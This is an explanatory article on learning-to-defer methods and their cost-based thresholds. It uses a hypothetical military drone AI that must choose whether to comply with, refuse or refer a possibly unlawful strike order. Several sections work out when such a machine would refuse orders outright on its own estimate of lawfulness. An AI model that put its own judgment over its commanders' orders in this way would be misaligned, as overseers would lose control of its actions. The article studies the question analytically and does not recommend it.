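# Learning to defer to human operators, and when human-AI teams beat either alone

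## Doubtful orders and the choice to comply, refuse or refer

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies systems that decide some cases and hand the rest to a person. A hospital might use a model that reads most chest X-rays and passes certain ones to a radiologist, whose reading is final. The model selects which to pass on by comparing its likely error with the radiologist's, which it learns to estimate from past readings. The method is part of wider research on human-AI teams, which studies when a person and a machine together decide more accurately than the better of the two would alone.

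Armed forces would face a version of this problem if a military AI received an order that might be unlawful. Nobody has published a test of deferral on military orders, so conclusions about them have to be inferred from civilian experiments and from the law that binds soldiers.

Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, gives a good example of a doubtful order. A commander orders a drone operator to fire a missile at a boat carrying alleged "narcoterrorists", whose only threat is the drugs they are supposedly taking to the United States. According to Maurer, a retired Army officer and military lawyer, nothing in the official explanation of orders to a named subordinate marks this one as unlawful. It comes down the chain of command, relates to a military mission and violates no right of the operator. It may still exceed the president's constitutional powers,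 break federal murder statutes or conflict with a treaty. The United States carried out at least 35 such strikes in 2025, and Maurer reports that most expert commentators thought them illegal.

Suppose the order goes to an AI system that controls the drone. The system could comply and fire. It could refuse, but then a lawful mission may fail for no reason. Or it could refer the order by holding fire, passing the order and the grounds for doubt to a commander or legal adviser, and acting on the answer.

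### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar engineering in the 1950s, explains why complying and refusing are both unsatisfactory. It applies to any judge, human or machine, who has to answer yes or no on imperfect evidence. The theory assumes that the judge combines everything suspicious about an order (the target, the wording, the authority of the person giving it) into a single score. Lawful orders mostly score low and unlawful orders mostly score high, but the two distributions overlap because some lawful orders look suspicious and some unlawful ones look routine.

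The judge must pick a threshold and refuse every order that scores above it. Refusing an unlawful order is a hit, and failing to refuse one is a miss. Refusing a lawful order is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of unlawful orders that the judge refuses, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of lawful orders that the judge refuses.

How well the judge tells the two kinds of order apart is a separate matter from where the threshold sits. The measure of it is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two distributions in units of their standard deviation. If both distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide,

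d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. A judge with H = 84% and F = 16% has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2.

In this invented example, the judge receives 1,000 orders, of which 20 are unlawful, so the base rate (the share of orders that are in fact unlawful) is 2%. Lawful orders score 0 on average, and unlawful ones score 2.

| Threshold | Unlawful orders refused | Unlawful orders carried out | Lawful orders refused |
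|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 3 | 155 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| 3 | 3 | 17 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 catches 14 more unlawful orders and blocks 154 more lawful ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a higher d′. In 1,000 orders, a judge with a d′ of 3 and a threshold midway between the averages would miss about one unlawful order and wrongly refuse about 65 lawful ones. That is much better, but 65 wrongful refusals is still a lot for an army. The number stays high because nearly all orders are lawful, so even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits.

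Where should the threshold go? To minimise expected cost, the judge should refuse when the evidence is more than

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrongful refusal ÷ cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from an unlawful order as from a lawful one, where p is the base rate. With p = 2% the first factor is 49. If the two errors cost the same, the best threshold is about 2.95, close to the bottom row of the table. The judge then makes some 18 mistakes in 1,000 orders, which sounds excellent until one notices that a judge who obeyed everything would make 20. Seventeen of the 20 unlawful orders go through. If a miss costs 49 times as much as a wrongful refusal, the best threshold drops to 1, and the force loses 155 lawful orders.

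In *The Discipline of Refusal*, Shulkitas (2026) describes two dangers for human officers. A force that executes any order will eventually execute a bad one, but "a force swift to refuse is a catastrophe waiting for an opportunity."

A system that can refer orders has two thresholds instead of one. If it complies below 1, refuses above 3 and refers everything in between, then on the same 1,000 orders it carries out three unlawful ones and wrongly refuses one lawful one. It refers 168, of which 14 are unlawful.

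The machine's own mistakes fall to four, but a human reviewer must now decide the other 168 orders, eleven in twelve of which are lawful. If the reviewer approves all of them, the outcome is the same as in the bottom row of the table, and if the reviewer blocks all of them, it is the same as in the top row. Referral helps only to the extent that the reviewer sorts these orders better than the machine's score would have.

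### Deferral, selective prediction and advice

Researchers have studied several ways of dividing decisions between a machine and a person, and results about one do not automatically hold for another.

In deferral, the machine hands a case to a person, whose decision stands. Learning to defer trains a model both to decide cases and to choose which ones to hand over, using data on how often the person errs. In selective prediction, the machine withholds its answer whenever its own confidence is low, regardless of how accurate the person is. Suppose a machine is 70% sure that an order is lawful, and the reviewer judges such orders correctly 60% of the time. A selective predictor with an 80% cut-off withholds its answer, but a deferring system keeps the case because the reviewer would probably do worse. If instead the machine is 90% sure and the reviewer is right 97% of the time, the selective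 predictor answers, while the deferring system hands the case over unless the gain in accuracy is too small to justify the reviewer's time.

When the machine gives advice, it shows its answer and the person decides every case, including the easy ones. The person may ignore a correct answer or follow a wrong one, so the pair's accuracy depends on how the person responds to the machine's answers. Walker-Munro argues in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that soldiers need procedures for questioning an autonomous system's advice, since they may face criminal responsibility for acting on it.

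### What the law asks of a soldier

US military law is the obvious place to look for a standard, though it does not bind a machine as it binds a soldier, and it sets a high threshold for refusal. *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reprints the main texts. It comes from the Orders Project, a non-partisan initiative that connects service members with lawyers. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for US military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it does so at their own risk. The inference does not extend to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Conscience, religion and personal philosophy do not excuse disobeying a lawful order. A military judge decides whether the order was lawful, in practice long after the soldier had to act.

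The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires service members to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on the shipwrecked. They do not have to screen their superiors' orders for "questionable points of legality", and may presume that an order is lawful unless they specifically know otherwise. The duty to refuse is also more limited when the subordinate is not competent to evaluate whether the order breaks the rule. That last limit makes sense for a private who cannot see the target, but less sense for a machine that might have the treaties, the rules of engagement and the targeting data. Whether such a machine should also be allowed to presume that orders are lawful is an open question.

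The penalties also favour obedience. Willful disobedience of a superior officer's lawful command carries up to five years' confinement, and in time of war it can carry death. Maurer points out that no criminal provision directly punishes obeying an unlawful order. A soldier who obeys can be punished only for the underlying crime, and has a defence unless he or she knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. When an order's legality is unclear, refusing therefore carries nearly all the personal legal risk. Maurer adds that military law does not exactly define an unlawful order. He wants Congress to define it and to make obeying such an order an offence, which in signal detection terms would increase the soldier's penalty for a miss.

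A soldier given an order that is doubtful but not patently illegal should usually seek advice or clarification. Army doctrine, as Maurer quotes it, tells soldiers facing a complex question to seek legal counsel, or to use their best judgement if there is no time. Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's General Counsel, likewise told service members to raise questions through appropriate channels and consult the command's legal adviser when appropriate. Australian law is similar. According to Walker-Munro, soldiers there may presume that an order is lawful if it is not clearly illegal, but they must seek clarification of an ambiguous order, and must act within the laws of armed conflict if they can't get it.

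The Orders Project's *Responding to Potentially Unlawful Orders* (December 2025), a one-page guide, recommends getting the order in writing and seeking advice at once from the chain of command, a military lawyer, an inspector general or a chaplain. This is only partly like referring the decision, because its instructions include "Do not delay compliance while seeking clarification", and soldiers are to assume they must comply immediately unless told otherwise. This advice reflects the Manual for Courts-Martial, under which an order requires immediate compliance unless it explicitly or implicitly allows delay. A soldier who declares an intention not to obey such an order, and takes no step to carry it out, has already disobeyed.

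Soldiers who question an order are generally expected to carry it out while they wait for an answer. Shulkitas proposes something comparable for orders that are lawful but seem to threaten the constitutional structure. The officer would send a written concern to the commander and copy an inspector general, while the authorised decision-maker kept control of execution. An AI system that held fire until a lawyer replied would go further than current guidance allows most soldiers to go. A system that referred the order while carrying it out would stay closer to that guidance but would not protect the people on the boat.

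Senior officers have received different advice. In November 2025, Brig. Gen. Eric Widmar, then legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told the chairman, Gen. Dan Caine, that commanders who are unsure about an order should consult their legal adviser, and that those who conclude it is unlawful should consider asking to retire. The account comes from unnamed sources in Bertrand and Cohen's December 2025 CNN report, *Top lawyer for military joint chiefs told chairman that officers should retire*. The sources said Widmar did not mention a duty to disobey. Maurer told the reporters that guidance without that duty would not be a legitimate statement of military ethics and law. Retirement is also an odd response to a doubtful order, since the order passes to the next person.

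Widmar also reportedly said that only the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can decide whether the president's orders are lawful, because an executive order of February 2025 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on the whole executive branch, including troops. That office had already concluded in September that the boat strikes were legal. If Widmar's reading is right, a system that referred the drone order to a military lawyer would have been told the order was lawful, however strong the grounds for doubt, because the lawyer was not free to conclude otherwise.

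### The legal adviser

The treaty basis for the lawyer who would receive such a referral is Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that covers international armed conflicts. It requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders when needed, at the appropriate level of command. They advise on how to apply the Conventions and the Protocol, and how to instruct the armed forces in them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that the drafters wanted commanders to have help because they saw hostilities becoming more legally and technically complex. The ICRC also considers the duty part of customary law. The United States has never ratified the Protocol and objects to many of its provisions, but not to this one.

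Article 82 gives the legal adviser a narrower job than a designer of referral systems might hope. The adviser serves commanders, so the treaty does not entitle a private soldier or a machine at the end of the chain of command to legal advice. The adviser has no veto and advises only on humanitarian law, which leaves out questions such as the president's constitutional authority to order the boat strikes.

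US practice is similar. *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025) sums up the relationship between commanders and judge advocates, the US forces' uniformed lawyers, with a military saying: "JAGs advise; commanders decide". Commanders are supposed to choose among lawful options, and they remain accountable for the choice whatever the lawyer said. By statute, nobody in the Department of Defense may interfere with the independence of the services' top lawyers or of the legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. About 5,000 judge advocates are on active duty, roughly one for every 260 service members.

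Referral to a legal adviser is not deferral in the strict sense, because the adviser only gives an opinion. The commander decides the case, and may be the person who gave the order.

### Whether any fielded system judges orders

No public source describes a military AI in service that assesses whether its orders are lawful and then refuses or refers them. Legal scholars discuss such a system as a future possibility. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether an "embodied artificial intelligence" should refuse an order that appears manifestly unlawful, and write about what such a machine "may be capable of".

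The nearest thing in use is GenAI.mil, a chatbot website the Pentagon launched in December 2025. According to an official account on Joint Base San Antonio's website, it put a version of Google's Gemini on the desktops of all military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. The department later added versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Staff can ask these models legal questions, and at least one person apparently has. Futurism's *Strike One* describes a Reddit screenshot in which an alleged Pentagon insider asked GenAI.mil about a hypothetical commander who orders a second missile to kill two survivors clinging to a wrecked boat. The chatbot replied that the order was "unambiguously illegal" and that a service member would have to disobey it. If the screenshot is genuine, the chatbot gave only advice and left every decision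 to the user. The case was also an easy one, since firing on the shipwrecked is the Law of War Manual's own example of a clearly illegal order.

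## The rule for handing a case to a fallible human

A system that can refer orders to a human needs a rule for choosing which ones. The oldest such rule, designed for machines that read printed numbers, sets a fixed penalty for not answering.

### Chow's fixed price

In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow analysed a machine that reads numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Poor printing makes some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of guessing. A misreading carries the largest penalty, a rejection a smaller one, and a correct reading the smallest. Penalties can also differ between misreadings, since mistaking a four for an asterisk may be less serious than mistaking it for a nine. The machine calculates the expected penalty for each possible reading and for rejection, then chooses the option with the lowest expected penalty.

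Chow's 1970 paper treats the simpler case in which all misreadings are equally bad. Let a correct reading have a loss of 0, an error 1 and a rejection t. The machine should then reject a character whenever its most likely reading has a probability below 1 − t. If t is 0.1, the machine should reject a character whose best reading is 85% likely to be right, because accepting it has an expected loss of 0.15. It should accept one whose best reading is 95% likely to be right, because the expected loss is only 0.05. IEEE Press' *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. The much later *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the general form of the rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss of the best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining.

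The penalty t for a rejection is also the rate at which additional rejections prevent errors, because readings that only just qualify for rejection are wrong with probability t. At t = 0.1, ten more rejections prevent one error on average and hold up nine correct readings. If there are only two possible answers, a penalty above 0.5 rules out rejection, because the likelier answer is never wrong more than half the time.

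Characters rejected under Chow's rule went to "rescan or manual inspection", and the threshold t did not depend on how well the inspector could read a particular kind of smudged character. That is reasonable for numerals, which a clerk can nearly always read, but less reasonable for a doubtful order, which a commander or a lawyer may well misjudge.

### A price that depends on the reviewer

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty for handing over a case with the reviewer's expected loss on that case. The penalty is low if the reviewer usually gets such cases right and high if not. They proved that Chow's approach, which machine-learning researchers call rejection learning, is the special case in which the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for an infallible reviewer but for few human ones.

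Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and is bad at detecting the unpigmented kind. Rejection learning would send patients with that kind to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer.

Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. A second neural network, which also knew whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, simulated the human reviewer. The researchers made this reviewer unreliable on younger defendants by flipping its answers 30% of the time for those below the average age, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The model that had learned to defer sent the reviewer more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and at every rate of deferral it was more accurate than a model trained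 with a fixed penalty for deferring. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the reviewer alone. The size of the gain is weak evidence about real judges, who don't get part of the answer in advance, but the experiment shows why the penalty should vary from case to case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, stated the optimal rule for a system that only has to be right as often as possible. Write x for everything the machine can observe about a case. The system should defer when

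P(reviewer correct | x) ≥ the highest probability that the machine gives to any answer, given x.

If the machine decides, it should give its most likely answer, and its chance of error is one minus that answer's probability. If the reviewer decides, the chance of error is one minus the reviewer's probability of being correct. The system makes the fewest errors overall if it gives each case to whichever is less likely to be wrong. If asking the reviewer also adds a penalty c, measured in errors, the system should ask only when the reviewer's probability of being correct is higher than the machine's by at least c.

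The part of the system that makes this comparison is called the rejector, a name kept from Chow's problem. The system must estimate both probabilities, and it estimates the reviewer's from records of past decisions. The rule has not changed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) starts from the same comparison and lets the reviewer's accuracy vary over time.

### When one error costs more than the other

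Counting errors is a poor way to judge orders because it treats firing on civilians near a lawful target as no worse than cancelling a legitimate strike, which almost nobody believes. A reviewer might recognise 80% of unlawful orders (H = 0.8) and wrongly object to 10% of lawful ones (F = 0.1). If an order has a 3% chance of being unlawful, the machine is 97% likely to be right in complying, while the reviewer would be right about 90% of the time. Under the accuracy rule, the machine therefore complies without asking. With this reviewer and no fee for asking, it asks only when the probability that the order is unlawful is between 11% and 82%.

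In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier work on learning to defer for neglecting the unequal costs of different errors. They study bank fraud, and in their main setting accepting a fraudulent application costs about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest customer. They calculate a reviewer's expected cost from the reviewer's two error rates, the share of cases that are fraudulent, and the ratio of the two costs. The same calculation works for a single order if the probability that the order is unlawful replaces the share of fraud.

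Let p be that probability, given everything the machine knows about the order. (The base rate in the earlier example, 2%, is the average of p over all orders.) Suppose that carrying out an unlawful order costs 10, wrongly refusing a lawful one costs 1, and asking costs c whatever the answer. The reviewer's decision stands. The expected costs are then:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Comply | 10p |
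| Refuse | 1 − p |
| Defer | c + 10p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F |

The last row is the sum of the fee, the chance that the order is unlawful and the reviewer misses it, and the chance that it is lawful and the reviewer blocks it. All the figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much these errors harm an army, and a ratio of 10 to 1 is probably too low for an order to kill civilians.

Without a reviewer, the machine should comply as long as 10p is less than 1 − p, which means up to p = 1/11, or 9.1%. With a reviewer, deferring is cheaper than complying when

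c + 10p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F < 10p, which rearranges to p > (c + F) / (10H + F).

Deferring is cheaper than refusing when

c + 10p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F < 1 − p, which rearranges to p < (1 − F − c) / (10(1 − H) + 1 − F).

The range between these two values is the deferral band. For c = 0.1, H = 0.8 and F = 0.1, the lower edge is 0.2/8.1, or 2.5%, and the upper edge is 0.8/2.9, or 27.6%. The machine complies below the band, refuses above it and asks the human within it.

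Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1980) derives a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold for a physician who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. If the disease is unlikely enough, even a positive result would not justify treatment, and if it is likely enough, even a negative result would not justify withholding it. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas for the two thresholds that match the edges of the deferral band term by term. H becomes the test's sensitivity, F its false positive rate, and c its cost and possible harm to the patient.

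### How the band shrinks and disappears

With the fee held at 0.1, the band depends heavily on the reviewer:

| H | F | H − F | Deferral band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0% to 90.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.5% to 27.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7.5% to 10.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | none |

The top row is Chow's rule, with a reviewer who is never wrong. As the reviewer gets worse, the upper edge of the range in which the machine should ask falls furthest. Refusing an order that is 50% likely to be unlawful has an expected loss of 0.5. Sending it to the reviewer in the second row has an expected loss of 1.15, mostly because that reviewer lets through one unlawful order in five. So the machine should often refuse an order outright when it estimates a substantial chance that the order is unlawful, and should ask about orders it rates as probably lawful.

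The reviewer in the bottom row is better than chance, objecting to 40% of unlawful orders and 30% of lawful ones. But the formulas give a lower edge of 9.3% and an upper edge of 9.0%. No value of p can be above the lower edge and below the upper edge, so the machine should never ask this reviewer.

There is a general condition for a band to exist. Write Cm for the cost of carrying out an unlawful order and Cf for the cost of a wrongful refusal. A reviewer is most useful at the point where complying and refusing cost the same, which is p = Cf/(Cm + Cf). If deferring doesn't pay there, it doesn't pay anywhere. (As p moves away from this point in either direction, the cost of the machine's better option falls in a straight line to zero. The cost of deferring is also a straight line, and it never falls below zero. If it starts above the machine's cost, the two lines cannot cross.) At this point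 either action costs CmCf/(Cm + Cf), and deferring costs

c + (1 − H + F) × CmCf/(Cm + Cf).

Deferring is therefore cheaper only if

H − F > c(Cm + Cf)/(Cm·Cf).

With the illustrative costs, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 11/10 = 0.11. The reviewer in the third row exceeds this with 0.2, and the one in the bottom row is just below it with 0.1. Alves and colleagues build a similar requirement into their simulations. Each fraud analyst's decisions must have a lower average cost than automatically rejecting every flagged application, because otherwise that analyst would make the team worse.

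The right-hand side can also be written as c/Cm + c/Cf, so making unlawful orders more harmful hardly helps a weak reviewer qualify. If Cm rises from 10 to 1,000, the required gap between H and F only falls from 0.11 to just over 0.10. But the band moves. For the reviewer with H = 0.8 and F = 0.1, it drops to between 0.025% and 0.4%. The machine refuses everything above that, because a reviewer who misses a fifth of unlawful orders is too risky when a mistake is catastrophic.

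The fee matters more. For the same reviewer and the original costs, the band disappears once the fee c reaches 0.64, nearly two-thirds of the cost of a wrongful refusal. If the target will be gone by the time anyone replies, asking is as bad as refusing, so even a perfect reviewer isn't worth consulting. A limit on the reviewer's time has a similar effect. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) allows for a cap on the share of cases the machine may defer, which forces the machine to keep the cases where asking would help least.

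H − F depends on the reviewer's threshold for objecting as well as on skill. Suppose two lawyers both have a d′ of 2. One objects when the evidence passes the midpoint between typical lawful and typical unlawful orders, which gives H = 0.84, F = 0.16 and a band from 3.0% to 30.5%. The other presumes that orders are lawful and objects only to flagrantly unlawful ones, which gives H = 0.16, F = 0.001 and a band from 6.4% to 9.5%. Military law encourages something like that presumption in soldiers, and a legal adviser who shared it would be worth consulting on few orders, however well she knew the law.

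In the extreme case, the reviewer gives the same answer to everything. Widmar reportedly believes that a military lawyer would have had to call the order for the boat strikes lawful whatever the evidence. If so, H and F are both zero, and deferring is worse than complying by exactly c.

### What the band is worth

The earlier example of 1,000 orders, 20 of them unlawful, shows roughly how large the gain is. A machine with a d′ of 2 that must decide every order itself does best by refusing whenever p exceeds 9.1%. On average it carries out 8.4 unlawful orders and refuses 35.6 lawful ones, at a total cost of about 119.

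If the machine can defer to the reviewer with H = 0.8 and F = 0.1, it passes on about 134 orders, ten of them unlawful. Together, the machine and reviewer carry out 5.7 unlawful orders and refuse 19.2 lawful ones. Including a penalty of 13.4 for asking, the total is about 90, a quarter less than before. If the reviewer alone decided all 1,000 orders, the total would be 138, even with no penalty for asking. So a reviewer who does worse than the machine overall can still be worth asking about some orders. With the weaker reviewer (H = 0.5, F = 0.3), the machine defers about 16 orders and lowers the total by less than 1%.

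These figures assume that the machine's probabilities are correct. A lower edge of 2.5% requires it to distinguish an order with a 2% chance of being unlawful from one with a 3% chance, which is difficult. If it assigns a probability of 1% to orders whose true probability is 5%, it will carry them out at an expected loss of 0.5 each, compared with about 0.3 for deferring. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* makes the same point about Chow's rule, which does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper recommends a separate threshold for each class and reports better results with this method on remote-sensing images.

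Bad probabilities also undermine Chow's method for calculating a system's error rate from how its rejection rate changes with t, without checking any answers. The method would be very useful for orders, since a court may rule on them years later or never, but overconfident probabilities would make the calculated error rate too low.

### Easy cases and hard cases

The derivation also assumes, less obviously, that H and F are the same for every order. Chow's 1957 framework could handle that case because it let the loss from a rejection depend on which character was really on the page. Similarly, the loss from deferring is c + 10(1 − H) for an unlawful order and c + F for a lawful one. Chow's framework does not let the loss vary with the evidence, so it cannot represent a reviewer who is good on some unlawful orders and bad on others.

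Real reviewers probably do vary like this. Alves and colleagues argue that human errors are likely to depend on a case's difficulty, and they gave their simulated fraud analysts error rates that changed with the details of each application. For orders, the worry is that those that are hard for a machine to judge are also hard for a lawyer.

Suppose a legal adviser is tested on 100 unlawful orders and 1,000 lawful ones, and scores H = 0.8 and F = 0.1. That sounds like the reviewer with the wide band. But the results might break down like this:

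| Orders | Number | Share the adviser calls unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful, blatant | 70 | 95% |
| Unlawful, doubtful | 30 | 45% |
| Lawful, routine | 900 | 7% |
| Lawful, doubtful | 100 | 37% |

On the doubtful orders H − F is only 0.08, below the required 0.11, so the machine should not ask about any of them. On the rest H − F is 0.88, and the band would run from 1.8% to 58%. If the doubtful orders are those to which the machine gives a probability between 5% and 20%, the band splits in two, from 1.8% to 5% and from 20% to 58%. In the gap the machine decides for itself, although the choice between complying and refusing is hardest there. A smaller decline in the adviser's accuracy would narrow the band without splitting it.

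Two fixed thresholds on p cannot produce such a gap. Madras and colleagues had a related problem with the simulated reviewer who was unreliable about younger defendants. A simple version of their system, which deferred whenever the model's score fell between two thresholds, could not adapt to that reviewer because the score did not indicate which group a defendant belonged to. They had to use a version that also used the defendant's details. Someone designing a system for orders would likewise need the adviser's H and F on particular kinds of order, because an overall score could be badly misleading.

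There is also reason to expect H − F to be small on doubtful orders. Suppose the machine has identical information about two orders, one lawful and one unlawful. A reviewer with only that information cannot tell them apart either, and will object to both equally often. H then equals F for such orders, and if the machine's probabilities are right, asking the reviewer is never worth a fee. The saving of a quarter in the example of 1,000 orders depends on a reviewer who can tell such orders apart.

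To do that, the reviewer needs information that the machine lacks. Mozannar and colleagues' model lets the human use different evidence from the classifier, and Mou and colleagues point out that a reviewer with such information could outperform even the best possible classifier. (A reviewer can also help by correcting a machine whose probabilities are wrong, as long as the two do not make the same mistakes.) In the drone case, a legal adviser might have read a classified legal opinion, or could phone the commander to ask what the boat's crew were doing. An adviser who received only the text of the order and the machine's summary of the facts would have much less to add.

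## Training a model to defer from records of human decisions

To apply the deferral rule, a model has to learn from past cases how likely it and the reviewer are to be right.

### What goes in and what comes out

Each training record contains the case, the true answer and the reviewer's answer. The two answers must come from different sources, or the reviewer would look infallible. In the chest X-ray example of Mozannar and colleagues, the true answer might be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the reviewer a single radiologist who had no part in that consensus. The records leave out some of what the reviewer knew. If she had read the patient's notes, the model learns only that she was right more often than the image alone would explain.

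Training produces the rejector and a classifier, which can answer any case. The measure of success is the system error, the share of cases in which the final decision is wrong, whether the classifier or the reviewer made it. If the classifier decides 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 35 wrong, and the reviewer gets 15 of the other 300 wrong, the system error is 5%.

The goal of training is to make the system error on past cases as low as possible, but gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can't minimize an error count directly. It calculates how the loss would change if each of the model's weights moved slightly, then moves them all in the direction that lowers the loss. A slight change in a weight usually alters no decision, so the error count stays the same or occasionally jumps by one, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

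Learning to defer is computationally hard even for very simple models. Mozannar and colleagues studied a classifier and a rejector that each divide the cases with a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions), on data where some such pair makes no errors. They proved that no efficient algorithm can reliably find a pair even slightly better than coin-tossing unless two classes of computational problem, NP and RP, are the same, which few computer scientists expect. Without the option to defer, a perfect straight-line classifier is easy to find when one exists.

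Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that gradient descent can reduce. They hope that the model with the lowest surrogate loss also makes the fewest errors.

### Deferral as an extra answer

In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag published the first surrogate loss for deferral that came with a proof of this for problems with any number of answers. It treats "defer" as one more answer. For an X-ray that shows either pneumonia or clear lungs, the network produces three scores: "pneumonia", "clear" and "defer". A function called softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, and the system picks the option with the largest share. The loss on one case is

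−ln(share of the true answer) − R × ln(share of "defer"),

where R is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 if not. The negative logarithm of a share is zero when the share is 1 and grows without limit as the share approaches zero. The first term therefore pushes up the true answer in every case. The second pushes up "defer", but only in cases the reviewer got right.

Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and a half-trained network gives "pneumonia" a share of 0.3, "clear" 0.5 and "defer" 0.2. If the radiologist correctly reported pneumonia, the loss is 1.20 + 1.61 = 2.81. If she missed it, the second term disappears and the loss is 1.20. The next training step moves the three scores in proportion to these amounts:

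| Score | Radiologist was right | Radiologist was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | up 0.4 | up 0.7 |
| Clear | down 1.0 | down 0.5 |
| Defer | up 0.6 | down 0.2 |

Over many cases these pushes balance out. Suppose that, among X-rays the model can't tell apart, 70% of the patients have pneumonia and the radiologist is right about 80% of them. The average loss is lowest when the shares of "pneumonia", "clear" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, or 39%, 17% and 44%. The model defers because the radiologist's accuracy of 0.8 is higher than the 0.7 probability of pneumonia, as the optimal rule requires. Researchers call such a loss consistent, meaning that a model able to represent any function, trained on unlimited data, would follow the optimal rule.

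The earlier loss function from Madras and colleagues is not consistent. When Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, the system learned never to defer. The network fit its training images almost perfectly, so its training loss fell towards zero while the reviewer's loss stayed the same.

Training the classifier and rejector together can also let the classifier specialise in the cases the reviewer gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag showed this on artificial data with two groups of cases, one of which the simulated reviewer judged as well as anyone could. A linear classifier could not fit both groups. Joint training had no advantage over separate training with the original loss, but it won by an average of 6.4 percentage points over 200 trials when the researchers changed the loss so that the classifier ignored every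 case the reviewer had got right. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) pointed out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that this change gives up consistency.

### Estimating how often the reviewer is right

Researchers later found several faults in the 2020 loss. Verma and Nalisnick looked at what it implies about the reviewer's accuracy. In the example above, "defer" has a share of 44%, and dividing 0.44 by the remaining 0.56 gives the radiologist's accuracy of 80%. The result is a valid accuracy only if the share is at most one half, but softmax allows larger shares, and a share of 60% would imply that the radiologist is right 150% of the time.

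Verma and Nalisnick trained a model on CIFAR-10 with a simulated reviewer who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the other five. The model estimated the reviewer's accuracy at above 100% for 39.4% of the test images. Even after the researchers capped these estimates at 100%, predicted and actual accuracy differed by 7.6 percentage points on average.

A system that only compares shares can still choose correctly with such numbers. A system for military orders would also have to calculate expected harm, and if it overrated the reviewer, it would refer orders it should refuse. If it assumed the earlier reviewer with H = 0.8 and F = 0.1 was infallible, it would refer orders with up to a 90% chance of being unlawful, when it should refuse any above 27.6%.

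Verma and Nalisnick's remedy was a one-vs-all loss, which drops the softmax and treats each score as a separate yes-or-no prediction. The formula 1/(1 + e^−score) turns the "defer" score into an estimated probability that the reviewer was right, which always lies between 0 and 1. This loss is also consistent. It cut the average gap on CIFAR-10 from 7.6 to 3.0 points, and accuracy was as good or slightly better. Its disadvantage is that the probabilities of the possible answers no longer have to add up to 100%.

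### When asking has a price

Both losses run into trouble when consulting the reviewer carries a fixed fee. The reason is visible in the general form of the 2020 loss, which allows for unequal costs. It multiplies the negative logarithm of each option's share by a weight, equal to the cost of the worst option in that case minus the option's own cost. With the illustrative costs used earlier (10 for carrying out an unlawful order, 1 for a wrongful refusal and 0.1 for asking), the weights are:

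| Order | Reviewer | Comply | Refuse | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | objects | 0 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Unlawful | approves | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Lawful | approves | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Lawful | objects | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Unlawful orders get about ten times as much weight in the loss as lawful ones, as they should. But when the reviewer is wrong, the loss also gives the machine's wrong action a weight of 0.1. Without the fee, those two entries would be zero.

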